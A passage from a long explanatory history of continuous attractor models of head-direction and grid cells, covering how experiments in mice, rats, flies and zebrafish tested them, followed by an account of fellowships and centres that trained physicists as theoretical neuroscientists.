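in radians per second. With τ at 10 milliseconds and J₁ at 16.5, following a turn of 90 degrees per second takes a v of about 0.26, less than 2% of J₁. The offset connections can therefore be much weaker than those that maintain the bump.

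In 1996 Kechen Zhang derived weights of this kind for a more realistic bump and simulated the result. In his model, turning speed changes the synapses within a single ring, without any rotation cells. Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish* that experimenters can tell the two mechanisms apart by what the cells respond to. The cells in Zhang's original model are tuned only to direction, whereas the model of Skaggs and colleagues needs some cells that respond to both the head's direction and the way it is turning. Data from flies and zebrafish favour the model with rotation cells.

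Errors in path integration add up, so Skaggs and colleagues also gave their network a way to learn landmarks. Suppose that a visual cell fires whenever a white card is straight ahead. A version of Hebb's rule strengthens its connections to the head-direction cells active at that moment and weakens those to the rest. If the card is far away, its direction hardly changes as the rat moves about, so the visual cell develops strong connections to a few head-direction cells. A nearby card appears in many directions, so the connections remain weak and spread out. They predicted that a card at the edge of a cylinder would control the head-direction cells more strongly than one halfway to the centre. They also predicted that hot or cold water in the ears, which stimulates the balance organs, would make the head-direction cells fire in periodic bursts in the dark, as the bump went round and round.

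They did not simulate the model. Redish, Elga and Touretzky (1996), in *A coupled attractor model of the rodent head direction system*, simulated theirs with head movements that the experimentalists Tad Blair and Patricia Sharp had recorded in rats. Their model had one ring for the postsubiculum and another for the anterior thalamus, which also contains head-direction cells. "Matching" connections kept the two bumps aligned, and "offset" connections, shifted by 10 degrees, became active during turns. In runs of up to three minutes, the error usually stayed below 20 degrees. During turns, the bump in the thalamus ran about 10 milliseconds ahead of the other, compared with the lead of 20 to 40 milliseconds that experimenters had found in rats.

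This accuracy depended on doubtful assumptions, which Redish and colleagues listed. To follow turns of up to 600 degrees per second accurately, the model needed excitatory cells with a time constant below 2 milliseconds. At a more realistic 10 milliseconds, it was accurate only up to 100 degrees per second. It also required an attractor in the anterior thalamus, where anatomists had found few or no connections between cells.

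Redish and colleagues proposed testing directly whether the system is an attractor by injecting noise into the postsubiculum with electrical stimulation. If it is an attractor, the activity should become disordered and then return to a well-formed bump, even in darkness. Any two cells should also have the same difference in preferred direction as before. If each cell took its direction separately from some outside source, the cells would have no way to restore order among themselves.

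### Eye position and the tuning problem

Skaggs and colleagues suggested that their mechanism might also apply to eye position. The command that makes the eyes jump to a new position lasts only a moment, but certain neurons in the brainstem keep firing at a rate that depends on where the eyes are pointing. In 1996 Sebastian Seung, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, described this memory as a line attractor. Eye position has a left and a right limit, so the stable states form a line rather than a ring. The network stores eye position in the firing rates of a fixed group of cells rather than in the location of a bump of activity.

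As in the self-exciting group, the memory lasts for τ / (1 − w), where τ is the cells' time constant and w is the feedback. If τ is 100 milliseconds and the eyes should hold their position for 20 seconds, 1 − w must be 0.005, so the feedback must be within 0.5% of 1. If it is 0.5% above 1, the activity runs away, doubling about every 14 seconds. If τ is 10 milliseconds, the tolerance is only 0.05%. If 15 equal neurons with a τ of 100 milliseconds supply a feedback of 0.995 and one of them dies, w drops to 0.929 and the memory lasts 1.4 seconds.

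A large ring handles changes in overall strength much better, because the width of the bump adjusts until the feedback is 1. Raising J₁ by 10% in the example above narrows the bump only from 100 to about 97 degrees. But the ring needs symmetry. If the weights are stronger in some places than in others, the floor of the valley is no longer level, and the bump slides to the nearest low point. Skaggs and colleagues expected small irregularities to do little harm and large ones to leave only a few stable directions.

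Random spiking causes a different error. In *High-resolution spatial memory requires grid-cell-like neural codes*, Cotteret, Kymn and colleagues (2025) distinguish drift, which comes from uneven synapses and always leads to the same places, from diffusion, a random walk caused by noise. In diffusion, the average squared error grows in proportion to time, so the typical error doubles when the waiting time quadruples. One remedy is to add small dents to the valley floor so that the bump stays in the nearest one, but this limits how many positions the network can tell apart. In simulations of a line attractor, eight dents held the bump, but 16 were so close together that noise carried it from one to the next. Cotteret and colleagues propose using neurons that each fire at several positions, which lets a network hold more positions without crowding its stable states together. Their network of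 4,096 neurons held a position on a one-metre track to about a millimetre despite noise and uneven synapses.

Noorman and colleagues showed that a ring of just six neurons can hold any direction, but only if J₁ is exactly 2.4, 4 or 12. Theorists had long assumed that a smooth ring requires a very large number of neurons, because a bump on a few neurons would stop at preferred places. For example, when J₁ is 12, two neighbouring neurons are active, and to move the bump slightly, one has to become more active and the other less. The feedback for such a change is J₁/12, which must equal 1 for the change to last. A small ring therefore needs precise tuning, as the line attractor does.

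### From the ring to the torus

Theorists needed a second dimension to model an animal's position. They first used sheets of neurons to model place cells, hippocampal neurons that typically fire in a single part of an environment. But a rat can walk further than any sheet extends. In 1997, Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton suggested connecting the sheet's opposite edges, so that a bump leaving on the right comes back on the left. Joining the left and right edges makes a tube, and joining the two ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a doughnut. As the rat walks in a straight line, the bump circles the torus, and the same neurons fire again at regular distances.

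Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, point out that this model predicted cells that fire on a square lattice. In 2005, eight years after that prediction, experimenters in Norway reported grid cells, which also fire at many places in an environment, but in a triangular lattice rather than a square one.

In 2006 Mark Fuhs and David Touretzky obtained triangles from a sheet with open edges. If the excitation and inhibition around each neuron reach only a short way across the sheet, many bumps form instead of one. Each bump suppresses activity around itself, and the bumps pack together as closely as the inhibition allows. Coins pushed together on a table do the same, and each ends up with six neighbours. The pattern is roughly the sum of three sets of ripples:

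activity(x) ≈ constant + cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x)

Here x is a position on the sheet, and the vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ have equal lengths and point 120 degrees apart. The ripples have the wavelength λ that the weights amplify most, and neighbouring bumps are 2λ/√3 apart.

The states of such a network form a torus even if the network is a flat sheet. Shifting the pattern by one full spacing between bumps gives the same pattern again, so the different states correspond to the positions within one tile of the lattice, a rhombus. Leaving the tile on one side is the same as re-entering it on the opposite side. McNaughton and colleagues proposed, also in 2006, that a pattern of many bumps might guide the wiring of the young brain. The adult network would then have a single bump, with connections that form a torus. If the tile is a rhombus with 60-degree corners, one bump can make each neuron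 fire in a triangular lattice.

Theorists could move these patterns with offset connections, as in the ring, but needed cells for each direction of movement. The strength of the velocity input determines the spacing of the grid. If neighbouring bumps are 20 neurons apart, and the pattern moves by 40 neurons for each metre the rat walks, each neuron fires every 50 centimetres. In the early models, errors built up so quickly that landmarks would have had to correct the position estimate often. Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete showed in 2009 that a network driven only by speed and heading could produce regular triangular grids, whether its edges were joined or open. With plausible size and noise, it could track position for at most about 10 to 100 metres, or one to ten minutes.

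A single grid cannot distinguish places that are a whole number of spacings apart. Rats have a few groups of grid cells, called modules, each with its own spacing. Along a straight track, the combined pattern of two modules with spacings of 40 and 56 centimetres repeats only every 280 centimetres. Dorrell and Whittington argue that organising grid cells into modules makes path integration easy. All the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, so a step north always passes activity from a given cell to the same neighbour, wherever the rat is. A code with irregular firing places would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells. They also find that theories based on efficient coding alone can produce triangular lattices but not these shifted copies.

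### The rival theory of grid cells

Neil Burgess, Caswell Barry and John O'Keefe proposed a different explanation in 2007, the oscillatory-interference model. While a rat runs, its hippocampus and the neighbouring cortex show a theta rhythm of about eight cycles per second. The model compares this rhythm, of frequency f₀, with other oscillations whose frequency depends on the rat's movement:

fᵢ = f₀ + β s cos(φ − φᵢ)

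Here s is the rat's running speed, φ is its running direction, and φᵢ is the preferred direction of oscillation i. The faster the rat runs in the preferred direction, the faster the oscillation gets ahead of theta. The number of cycles it gains is β times the distance covered in that direction, so the phase difference tracks the rat's position along that direction. If β is 2.5 cycles per metre, the oscillation and theta come back into step every 40 centimetres. A neuron that receives three such oscillations, with preferred directions 120 degrees apart, fires where all three are in step with theta. These places form a triangular lattice with a spacing of about 46 centimetres.

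When it appeared, the model had one clear advantage: it explained why a grid cell's spikes come progressively earlier in the theta cycle as a rat crosses one of the cell's firing fields. This shift follows directly from an oscillation that runs faster than theta. The early attractor models did not address the shift, but theorists have since reproduced it by adding theta to attractor models.

The two theories differ most in what they require of groups of cells. With interference, each neuron could in principle form its grid on its own, but in an attractor network no cell has a grid by itself, so the cells in a module have to keep their relations to one another. The interference model also requires an oscillation, which an attractor does not. Dorrell and Whittington fault the interference model for not explaining why some grid cells also respond to the animal's heading. Attractor models need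 such cells to move the bump. Francesca Sargolini and colleagues reported them in 2006, the same year as the first attractor models of grid cells.

### What the models predicted

*CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on software for simulating these networks, compares the standing of continuous attractors to that of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. The comparison is generous, because Hodgkin and Huxley measured the curves in their equations before they calculated a spike, whereas theorists chose the ring's connection weights so that a bump would form. Noorman and colleagues note that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between head-direction cells in mammals.

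The case for the models therefore depends heavily on their predictions, but several of the results cited in their favour were already known when the models were proposed. Skaggs and colleagues knew in 1995 that pairs of head-direction cells shift together and that tuning survives in the dark, and they could cite recordings of cells that behaved like their rotation cells. The equations also imply that the bump persists in sleep, since it needs no sensory input, but neither Skaggs and colleagues nor Redish and colleagues mentioned this.

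| What attractor models require | Known when theorists proposed them? | Oscillatory interference, for grid cells |
|---|---|---|
| Cells keep fixed relations to one another | Head direction: yes, for pairs. Grid cells: partly, since neighbours share spacing and orientation | Not required |
| Tuning persists in darkness, with drift | Yes | Also expected, if the rat can sense its own movement |
| The same relations persist in sleep | No | Not required |
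| Population states form a ring (direction) or a torus (position) | No | Not required |
| Activity returns to a well-formed bump after a disturbance, even in darkness | No | No bump to restore |
| Some cells respond to both direction and turning, or to both position and heading | Direction and turning: yes. Position and heading: reported in the same year as the first models | Not explained |
| Wiring: connections depend on the difference in preferred direction or position, and offset connections move the bump | No | Not required; needs oscillations tuned to velocity |

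## How the continuous attractor models were tested in flies and rodents

By the mid-1990s theorists had detailed models of the rat's sense of direction but few ways to test them. While an animal is awake and moving, sensory input keeps its head-direction cells in agreement, so their activity looks much the same whether they form an attractor or each get their direction separately from the senses. To tell these possibilities apart, experimenters had to remove the sensory input, change it abruptly or override it.

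### Head-direction cells in sleeping mice

Sleep removes most of the sensory input. In a study published in 2015, György Buzsáki's laboratory at New York University recorded head-direction cells in seven mice while they foraged and slept. Silicon probes with many recording sites picked up about eight cells at a time in the anterior thalamus and about five in the postsubiculum. The team recorded from both areas at once in three of the mice.

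Two cells tended to fire together if their preferred directions were less than 60 degrees apart, and tended not to if they were further apart. This was true when the mice were awake, in REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams) and in slow-wave sleep. The team could therefore use the waking tuning curves to decode a direction from a sleeping mouse. In REM sleep the decoded direction drifted about as fast as an awake mouse turns its head, and about ten times as fast in slow-wave sleep.

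When no input holds it in place, a bump of activity on a ring should keep moving while the cells keep their relations to one another. The cells' activity did this while the mouse was motionless. The balance organs signal no turning when a mouse is still, so they cannot explain the result.

The recordings do not show where in the brain the ring is. Correlations between cells were stronger in the thalamus than in the postsubiculum, and thalamic activity predicted spikes in the postsubiculum better than the reverse. This is consistent with Redish and colleagues' model, which had an attractor in the thalamus, but the thalamic cells may instead receive an already formed bump from areas that send them input, such as the mammillary bodies.

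### How to detect a ring or a torus

The models also predict the shape of the cells' joint activity. If an experimenter records N cells, their firing rates at one moment are the coordinates of a point in N-dimensional space, and a long recording gives a cloud of such points. The cloud should lie close to a closed loop if the cells form a ring attractor, and close to a torus if they are grid cells from one module.

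Nobody can look at a cloud in 100 dimensions, but topological data analysis can identify its shape by counting its holes:

1. Put a ball of radius r around every point, starting with r at zero.
2. Increase r, so that the balls overlap and merge into larger shapes.
3. Note the radius at which each hole appears and the radius at which the growing balls fill it. The difference is the hole's lifetime.
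4. Keep the holes that last much longer than the rest. Noise also makes holes, but most of them fill quickly.
5. Shift each cell's spikes in time by a random amount and repeat the analysis. This destroys the relations between cells, so any holes that remain are due to chance.

Suppose 12 points are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each is the centre of a ball of radius r. Neighbouring balls touch when r reaches 0.26, forming a closed loop around a hole. The hole lasts until r reaches 1, when the balls meet at the centre. Four stray points at the corners of a square with sides of 0.5 also make a hole, but it lasts only from r = 0.25 to r = 0.35.

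Holes come in several kinds, and the number of each distinguishes the shapes that matter here.

| Shape | Separate pieces | Loops | Enclosed cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid lump | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hollow sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A doughnut-shaped torus has two loops, one around the tube and one around the hole, and a cavity inside the tube.

Two groups looked for the ring in 2019, both using recordings that Buzsáki's laboratory had published. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* reports that the neural activity had the topology of a ring, with one connected piece, one loop and no cavity, in both waking and REM sleep. Ila Fiete's group at MIT also found the same ring in both states, and used it to work out the mouse's head direction from neural activity alone. Because the two groups analysed the same mice, their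 agreement supports the method more than it adds evidence about brains. The ring in REM sleep supports an attractor. The ring in waking mice is weaker evidence, because directions themselves form a circle and any set of cells tuned to direction will therefore trace a ring as the animal turns.

### Grid cells in pairs

Burak and Fiete wrote in their 2009 paper *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* that proof of continuous attractors in the brain had "remained elusive". They thought grid cells offered a clearer test than other systems and that existing technology was good enough to carry it out.

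In 2013, Fiete and colleagues tested the continuous attractor model using 223 pairs of grid cells from earlier experiments. Her co-authors included Neil Burgess and Caswell Barry, who had proposed the rival oscillatory-interference model. The two cells in each pair had matching grids, with one shifted relative to the other. In an attractor network, this shift should stay fixed even when the grids change.

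Grids stretch or shrink when an experimenter suddenly resizes a familiar box, and in an unfamiliar enclosure they expand, become less regular and take about a week to recover. But the shift between two cells' grids stayed the same in both situations. It was also more stable than the position of either grid when the rats returned to a familiar enclosure after more than an hour. Place cells in the hippocampus rearrange their firing in a new environment, so they probably don't keep grid cells aligned.

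This evidence favours attractor models over the version of oscillatory interference in which each cell forms its grid alone. The samples in the most demanding conditions were small, with seven pairs of cells in the resized boxes and 24 in the new enclosures.

### The torus

Recordings from pairs of grid cells cannot reveal a torus in the population's activity. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* found in simulations that detecting the torus depends on how many neurons the analysis includes. The cells must also come from a single module. Experimenters could not record enough of them until engineers built Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles with hundreds of recording sites.

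Gardner, Hermansen, Burak and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, used these probes in three rats and identified six modules. Recordings made while the rats foraged in a square arena yielded 65 to 149 usable cells per module. The team reduced each module's cloud of points to six dimensions and then counted its holes. All six modules had one piece, two loops and one cavity, each lasting longer than any hole in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. The loops crossed at 60 degrees, as expected for a torus made by joining the opposite sides of a rhombus.

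The rats also ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, where the grid patterns of single cells were no longer strictly regular. The cells' joint activity still formed a torus, and each cell kept roughly the same position on it. A cell's position on the torus shifted by an average of 32 degrees between the arena and the track, compared with 136 degrees when the team matched cells at random. In five of the six modules, a cell's spikes in the arena depended more closely on position on the torus than on the rat's position in the room.

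As with the ring, finding the torus in waking rats does not alone prove that there is an attractor. Cells that fire on shifted copies of one lattice will trace a torus as the rat moves, whatever makes them fire that way. Sleep is again the harder test, and Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five of six modules during REM sleep and in four of six during slow-wave sleep.

They then looked into the failures. Some grid cells fire in bursts, and when the team analysed only the 69 bursting cells of one module, the torus appeared in slow-wave sleep too. They had sorted the cells by spike timing, not by whether they fitted a torus, but only after the first analysis had failed. The remaining module showed no torus in either kind of sleep, perhaps because it had only 72 cells.

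Later work has strengthened the result. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes a torus in the grid cell activity of mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed. The torus appeared in both electrode recordings and calcium imaging, which uses light to measure activity. A mouse on a wheel can only move forwards or backwards, so the second dimension cannot have come from its behaviour. *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* shows that the position decoded from grid cells sweeps rapidly outwards, alternating between left and right. The sweeps continue in darkness and in sleep, which suggests that the circuit itself generates them.

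The torus also appears before young animals navigate. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) recorded from rat pups and detected rings by day 9 after birth and the torus as early as day 10, when the pups' eyes and ears are still closed and they cannot yet walk on all fours. The pups began to explore around day 15 or 16, and their internal maps gradually lined up with landmarks and became stable by three weeks of age. Rats therefore do not need to explore to build the torus, but they do need experience to align it with the outside world. The finding fits the 2006 proposal by McNaughton and colleagues that spontaneous activity guides the wiring of the young brain, but it does not show how the connections form.

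### Other ways to produce a torus

The shape of the activity can differ from the shape of the wiring. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* describes simulations of 100 grid cells that learned their grids from 225 inputs, each tuned to a place. In some simulations the excitatory connections among the grid cells formed a torus, and in others only a ring. The activity had the same numbers of holes as a torus in 82 of 100 simulations with ring wiring and in 76 of 100 with torus wiring. Without excitatory connections among the grid cells, the activity formed a sheet with edges.

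The editors of *eLife* rated the evidence for the model's wider claims as incomplete. The model's inputs already carry the animal's position in two dimensions, and its cells learn their grids as a virtual animal explores. It is hard to see how such a network would keep a torus during sleep, or have one in a pup that has never explored. The simulations show, however, that a torus in waking animals is not enough to infer a two-dimensional wiring pattern.

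Rhythms in neural activity also affect whether the torus appears. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) moved each recorded spike by a small random time. Shifts of about 100 milliseconds made little difference, but shifts between 100 and 500 milliseconds broke up the torus while leaving the cells' grids in space largely intact. The periods of the theta rhythm and some slower rhythms lie in this range. They also simulated unconnected cells, each firing on its own grid, and these resembled the real data much more closely when a rhythm modulated their firing. A torus in a waking rat may therefore depend as much on rhythm as on connections. Failure to find one is also weak evidence against an attractor, since the rhythm may have been too faint or the cells too few.

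### A compass that a microscope can see

Mammalian head-direction cells are hard to study as a group because they are spread over large areas of the brain and not arranged by preferred direction. Kakaria and de Bivort (2017), in *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model*, give this as the reason fruit flies are much more convenient. The fly's compass neurons send their dendrites into the ellipsoid body, a physical ring small enough to view whole under a microscope.

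Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while the fly walked on a ball floating on air. A curved display around the fly turned as the fly turned the ball. The compass neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active, and a two-photon microscope recorded the glow in 16 wedges of the ring.

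One bump of activity moved around the ring as the fly turned. The bump was about 82 degrees wide in 15 flies that saw a single bright stripe and about 85 degrees wide in nine flies that saw a scene with many features, which is not a significant difference. If the activity had been a map of the scene, the scene with many features would have produced a wider and more complicated pattern. When the display had two identical stripes, there was still only one bump, which followed one stripe and occasionally switched to the other. When the experimenters suddenly moved a stripe, the bump followed it, sometimes at once and sometimes slowly.

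In darkness the bump followed the fly's turns, but errors built up over time. When the fly stood still, the bump usually stayed in place, in some cases for more than 30 seconds, about a hundred times longer than the slow fading of the protein's glow could explain.

Skaggs and colleagues' model would predict all of this, including the influence of landmarks. But Seelig and Jayaraman called their results only "suggestive of ring attractors". Watching the bump, as they had done, cannot show whether connections among the neurons hold it in place or it follows a bump formed elsewhere.

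### Overwriting the fly's direction

Sung Soo Kim, Jayaraman and colleagues resolved much of this doubt in 2017. They put a light-sensitive channel into flies' compass neurons, then used light to create a new bump of activity in one part of the ring while the flies flew in place. The new bump replaced the old one, stayed after the light went off and then moved normally. If each neuron had received its direction signal separately from outside the ring, the two bumps should have existed side by side, and the new one should have vanished when the light went off. The results fitted a network with excitation between near neighbours and inhibition all around the ring. Redish and colleagues had proposed much the same test for rats in 1996, using electrical stimulation instead of light.

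In the same year, two laboratories found the mechanism that turns the compass. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a loop in which a separate population of neurons signals turning speed and pushes the bump around the ring in darkness. Gaby Maimon's laboratory at Rockefeller University also identified this circuitry, which Neuroscience News' *Neural Circuit That Rotates a Fly’s Internal Compass Identified* described as the first such mechanism documented in any animal.

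### The wiring

In flies, researchers could also compare the models with the anatomy. Kakaria and de Bivort started from a catalogue of cell shapes that anatomists had made with light microscopes. They assumed a synapse wherever the output branches of one cell type overlapped the input branches of another, and simulated the resulting network of 60 neurons. The model produced a bump with all the main behaviours that Seelig and Jayaraman had seen, across a wide range of synaptic strengths.

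Researchers later used electron microscopes to map the fly's neurons and the synapses between them, producing a connectome. Noorman and colleagues describe two groups of "shift" neurons in it that respond to both direction and turning. These neurons receive input from the compass neurons and project back to them, as the rotation cells do in Skaggs and colleagues' model. Skaggs and colleagues had proposed this arrangement for rats about 25 years before anyone mapped it in a fly.

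In *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure—function relationships*, Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026) calculated how much input it takes to push a model ring of 25 neurons from one state to another. Rotating the bump took by far the least input, as expected if the floor of the energy valley is level. The most efficient way to rotate it is to add input ahead of the bump and remove input behind it, which is what the fly's two groups of shift neurons do when the fly turns.

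A match between a model and a connectome can still mislead. A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses, but not how excitable the cells are or how strong each synapse is. Modellers choose these values, often by adjusting them until the model with the real wiring works. If they then shuffle the wiring but keep the values, the shuffled network is at a disadvantage.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, measured how much this matters in models of three fly circuits. The comparison between real and shuffled wiring followed one of three rules:

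- Keep the values that suit the real wiring.
- Tune the values separately for each wiring.
- Tune them separately, but only within limits set by independent measurements.

Some conclusions depended on the choice of rule. A model of the fly's memory centre was nine percentage points more accurate with one set of real connections than with a shuffled set under the first two rules, but nine points less accurate under the third. Under every rule that Liu tested, however, the compass model held a persistent bump only with the real arrangement of connections.

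Liu's result makes it much less likely that modellers produced the fly's ring attractor by tuning. But Liu assumed the wiring map was accurate. Liu cites other work in which reconstructions of the compass circuit differed from each other about as much as the circuits of individual flies do, which was enough to stop some trained models from working.

As of 2024, there was no comparable map for mammalian head-direction cells, but the timing of their firing gives some indirect evidence of how they connect. A cell that regularly fires just before another probably excites it. Buzsáki's laboratory used such timing to identify a dozen head-direction cells in the postsubiculum that received input from head-direction cells in the thalamus. The connected cells had the same preferred direction, like the "matching" connections in Redish and colleagues' model. Because these connections run between two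 areas, they cannot show whether either area contains a ring.

In more recent work on mammals, Dorrell and Whittington report that connections estimated from spike timing match the shifted pattern that attractor models require between ordinary grid cells and those that also respond to heading. They call this "a ringing endorsement" of the model, which is fair for the part that moves the bump, though spike timing is a less direct measure of connections than observing the synapses.

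The closest vertebrate counterpart to the fly's heading circuit is in larval zebrafish. *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish* describes a bump of activity in the hindbrain that moves around as the fish turns. Electron microscopy showed that inhibitory neurons on opposite sides of the bump's path connect to each other, so each side can suppress the other, as in the ring models.

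### A small ring that works too well

The fly's compass also showed that a smooth ring needs far fewer distinct preferred directions than theorists had assumed. Under their assumption, a compass with so few would have dents in its energy valley. The bump would then slide to one of a few favoured directions when the fly stopped, fail to follow very slow turns, and speed up and slow down as it went around the ring during faster turns.

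Noorman and colleagues looked for these effects in flies walking in darkness. The flies varied, partly because walking on a ball is not quite like walking on the ground, but in several of them the compass was very accurate. When a fly stopped, the bump had usually hardly moved by the time it started walking again, and it did not tend toward particular directions. As the fly turned, the ratio of the bump's speed to the fly's turning speed was also about the same all around the ring.

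The team's solution for a ring of six neurons extends to other sizes. A ring of N neurons has N − 3 strengths of excitation at which the valley is exactly level. At each of these strengths, the number of active neurons stays the same wherever the bump is. Each group of active neurons acts as a short line attractor, and the lines join end to end to make the ring. As the bump moves, one neuron stops firing at the moment another starts, and the network moves onto the next line.

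Achieving this accuracy makes a small ring more sensitive to noise. The calculation also does not explain how a fly sets its synapses to the exact strengths required and keeps them there.

### Why the tests took so long

The delay depends on which prediction one counts. In this table, the head direction models date from 1995 and 1996, and the grid cell models date from 2006 to 2009.

| Prediction | Main test | Years after the model |
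|---|---|---|
| Head-direction cells keep their relations in sleep | Mice, 2015 | 19–20 |
| One bump follows turns and persists without input | Flies, 2015 | 19–20 |
| The network holds a direction that an experimenter imposes | Flies, 2017 | 21–22 |
| Cells that respond to direction and turning move the bump | Flies, 2017 | 21–22 |
| Population states form a ring, even in sleep | Mice, 2019 | 23–24 |
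| Grid cells keep their relations when their grids change | Rats, 2013 | 4–7 |
| Population states of grid cells form a torus, even in sleep | Rats, 2022 | 13–16 |

The main tests of the head-direction models thus came about two decades after the models were proposed, and the test of the torus came 13 to 16 years after it was predicted. The second gap is 25 years if counted from Samsonovich and McNaughton's 1997 model of place cells, which used a sheet with joined edges.

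Much of the delay was due to a lack of instruments. Seelig and Jayaraman used GCaMP6, a calcium-sensitive protein introduced only in 2013. Kim and colleagues also needed a way to activate chosen neurons with light while watching them through the microscope. Neuropixels probes appeared in 2017, five years before the paper on the torus, and the first large connectome of the fly's central brain appeared in 2020. *Grid-cell modules remain coordinated when neural activity is dissociated* credits techniques for recording dozens to hundreds of neurons at once with the general move from studying single cells to populations. Mathematicians had developed the analysis of holes only around 2000.

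A small version of the sleep test was probably possible in the 1990s, so better instruments do not explain every delay. The test needed only a few head-direction cells at a time, and experimenters already had pairs of them in 1995. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton, who was one of Skaggs's co-authors, had recorded large groups of hippocampal cells in sleeping rats by 1994. But the theorists had not mentioned sleep. By contrast, Burak and Fiete said in 2009 that tests based on pairs of grid cells were feasible, and Fiete helped carry one out four years later using existing data.

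Theorists had built their models for rats, but the most direct test was done in flies. Nobody could have planned an experiment on the fly's compass neurons in the 1990s, because nobody knew then that these neurons tracked the fly's direction.

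## Centres, fellowships and training grants for newcomers

Larry Abbott could spend a year learning neuroscience because he already had a post in physics and Marder's laboratory was at the same university. A physicist who had just finished a doctorate had neither advantage. From the mid-1980s, universities, private foundations and the American and German governments set up programmes that gave such people a salary, a laboratory to learn in and a way to meet one another.

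### Caltech's graduate programme

Between 1981 and 1983, Hopfield, the physicist Richard Feynman and the chip designer Carver Mead took turns teaching a course at Caltech called The Physics of Computation. Hopfield then wanted a graduate programme for students interested in both brains and computers. Other scientists there doubted its merits, and Hopfield credits the provost, Robbie Vogt, with getting it started a year or two earlier than would otherwise have been possible. Clavin tells this story in *The Roots of Neural Networks*, an article in Caltech's own magazine.

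The Computation and Neural Systems programme opened in 1986 with Hopfield as its first chair and Christof Koch as its first faculty hire. It admitted mathematically strong students from physics, engineering and mathematics departments. Hopfield says the students were so good that the sceptics soon became believers, "or at least willing participants". The programme now has nearly 40 faculty members and has produced more than 150 PhDs, or about four a year.

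### The Sloan-Swartz centres

One university training a few graduates a year could not supply enough theorists for the field. In the early 1990s neuroscience was still "long on experimentalists and short on theorists", Anthony Movshon of New York University recalls in The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support*. Charles Stevens, a professor at the Salk Institute in California, proposed a quicker way to train them. He would recruit people already trained in mathematics, physics, engineering or computer science and turn them into theoretical neuroscientists by placing them in experimental laboratories. He took the idea to Hirsch Cohen, a grant officer at the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds science and engineering.

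In 1994 Sloan paid for centres at the Salk Institute, Brandeis, Caltech, New York University and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They shared $7 million over three years, an average of about $470,000 per centre per year. Sloan renewed the grants in 1997 for another three years. Most of the money went to postdoctoral researchers from the physical sciences, though some centres also used part of it to hire faculty.

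Sloan and the US Department of Energy jointly ran a similar scheme that placed people with computing skills in molecular biology laboratories. Sloan Foundation (1999) lists nine awards for that year, eight of them to people with doctorates in physics, mathematics, engineering or computing. Each award was worth $100,000 over two years, including research expenses and the host's overheads. At that price, a neuroscience centre could have supported about nine fellows at a time if it had spent all its money on them.

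Sloan usually supports a new project for a few years and then leaves it to others. Cohen therefore persuaded Jerome Swartz, the engineer who created the handheld barcode scanner, to take over. Swartz's foundation became a co-sponsor in 2000, according to the Swartz Foundation's *Sloan-Swartz Centers for Theoretical Neurobiology*. The foundation later added centres at the University of California, San Diego (2002), Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2004), Columbia (2005), Yale and Princeton (2006) and Harvard (2007).

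Some later sums were much larger than Sloan's. In 2006 the Swartz Foundation announced a $12 million extension of the gift that supported the San Diego centre, more than all five original centres had received in their first three years. Sloan's contribution became small. The Sloan Foundation's *2004 Annual Report* lists only one grant under theoretical neurobiology, $16,000 for a workshop, and in 2012 the foundation gave $25,000 towards the centres' annual meeting.

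### Why fellows had their own salaries

A laboratory head normally pays a postdoctoral researcher out of a research grant and has to produce results in return. Paul Miller, who directs the Brandeis centre, says that such an employer has to hire "someone who's going to be productive right away". Even an able physicist will not be if they have never studied biology. Because Sloan and Swartz paid them, the fellows had time to learn the biology and get used to an experimental laboratory before anyone expected results.

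The arrangement also made it less risky for an experimentalist to take on a theorist. Ann Kennedy, now at the Scripps Research Institute, partly credits it for her postdoctoral post with the experimentalist David Anderson at Caltech. She says outside funding let Anderson "hedge his bets" and try things out without risking his laboratory's own money.

Fellows could also choose what to work on. The Swartz Foundation's *Swartz Research Initiative in Theoretical Neuroscience at Princeton University* says this freedom is an important goal because conventional funders will often support an established collaboration but not a young theorist still looking for a problem. Bialek, who helped launch the Princeton initiative, recalled that he had no "boss" as a postdoctoral researcher and wanted the same freedom for the fellows. The first group worked on subjects as different as how worms control their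 movements and how people reason about probabilities.

Such freedom could produce theories that no experimentalist would test. The programme guarded against this mainly by placing fellows in laboratories, where they would see, in Movshon's words, "how neuroscience actually functions in the wild". Fellows did not have to publish with their hosts.

The centres also affected their hosts. In April 2000 the US National Institute of Neurological Disorders and Stroke (NINDS), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), held a workshop on theory in neuroscience. Stephen Lisberger of UCSF told the workshop that the centre's fellows and visitors, including Bialek, had radically changed the thinking of many neuroscientists around them. According to the workshop's technical report, NINDS (2000), Sloan's money also helped Brandeis create a faculty post it could not have managed alone. Participants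 warned against expecting quick results, because people from different scientific cultures need time to learn from one another.

### What the outcome figures can show

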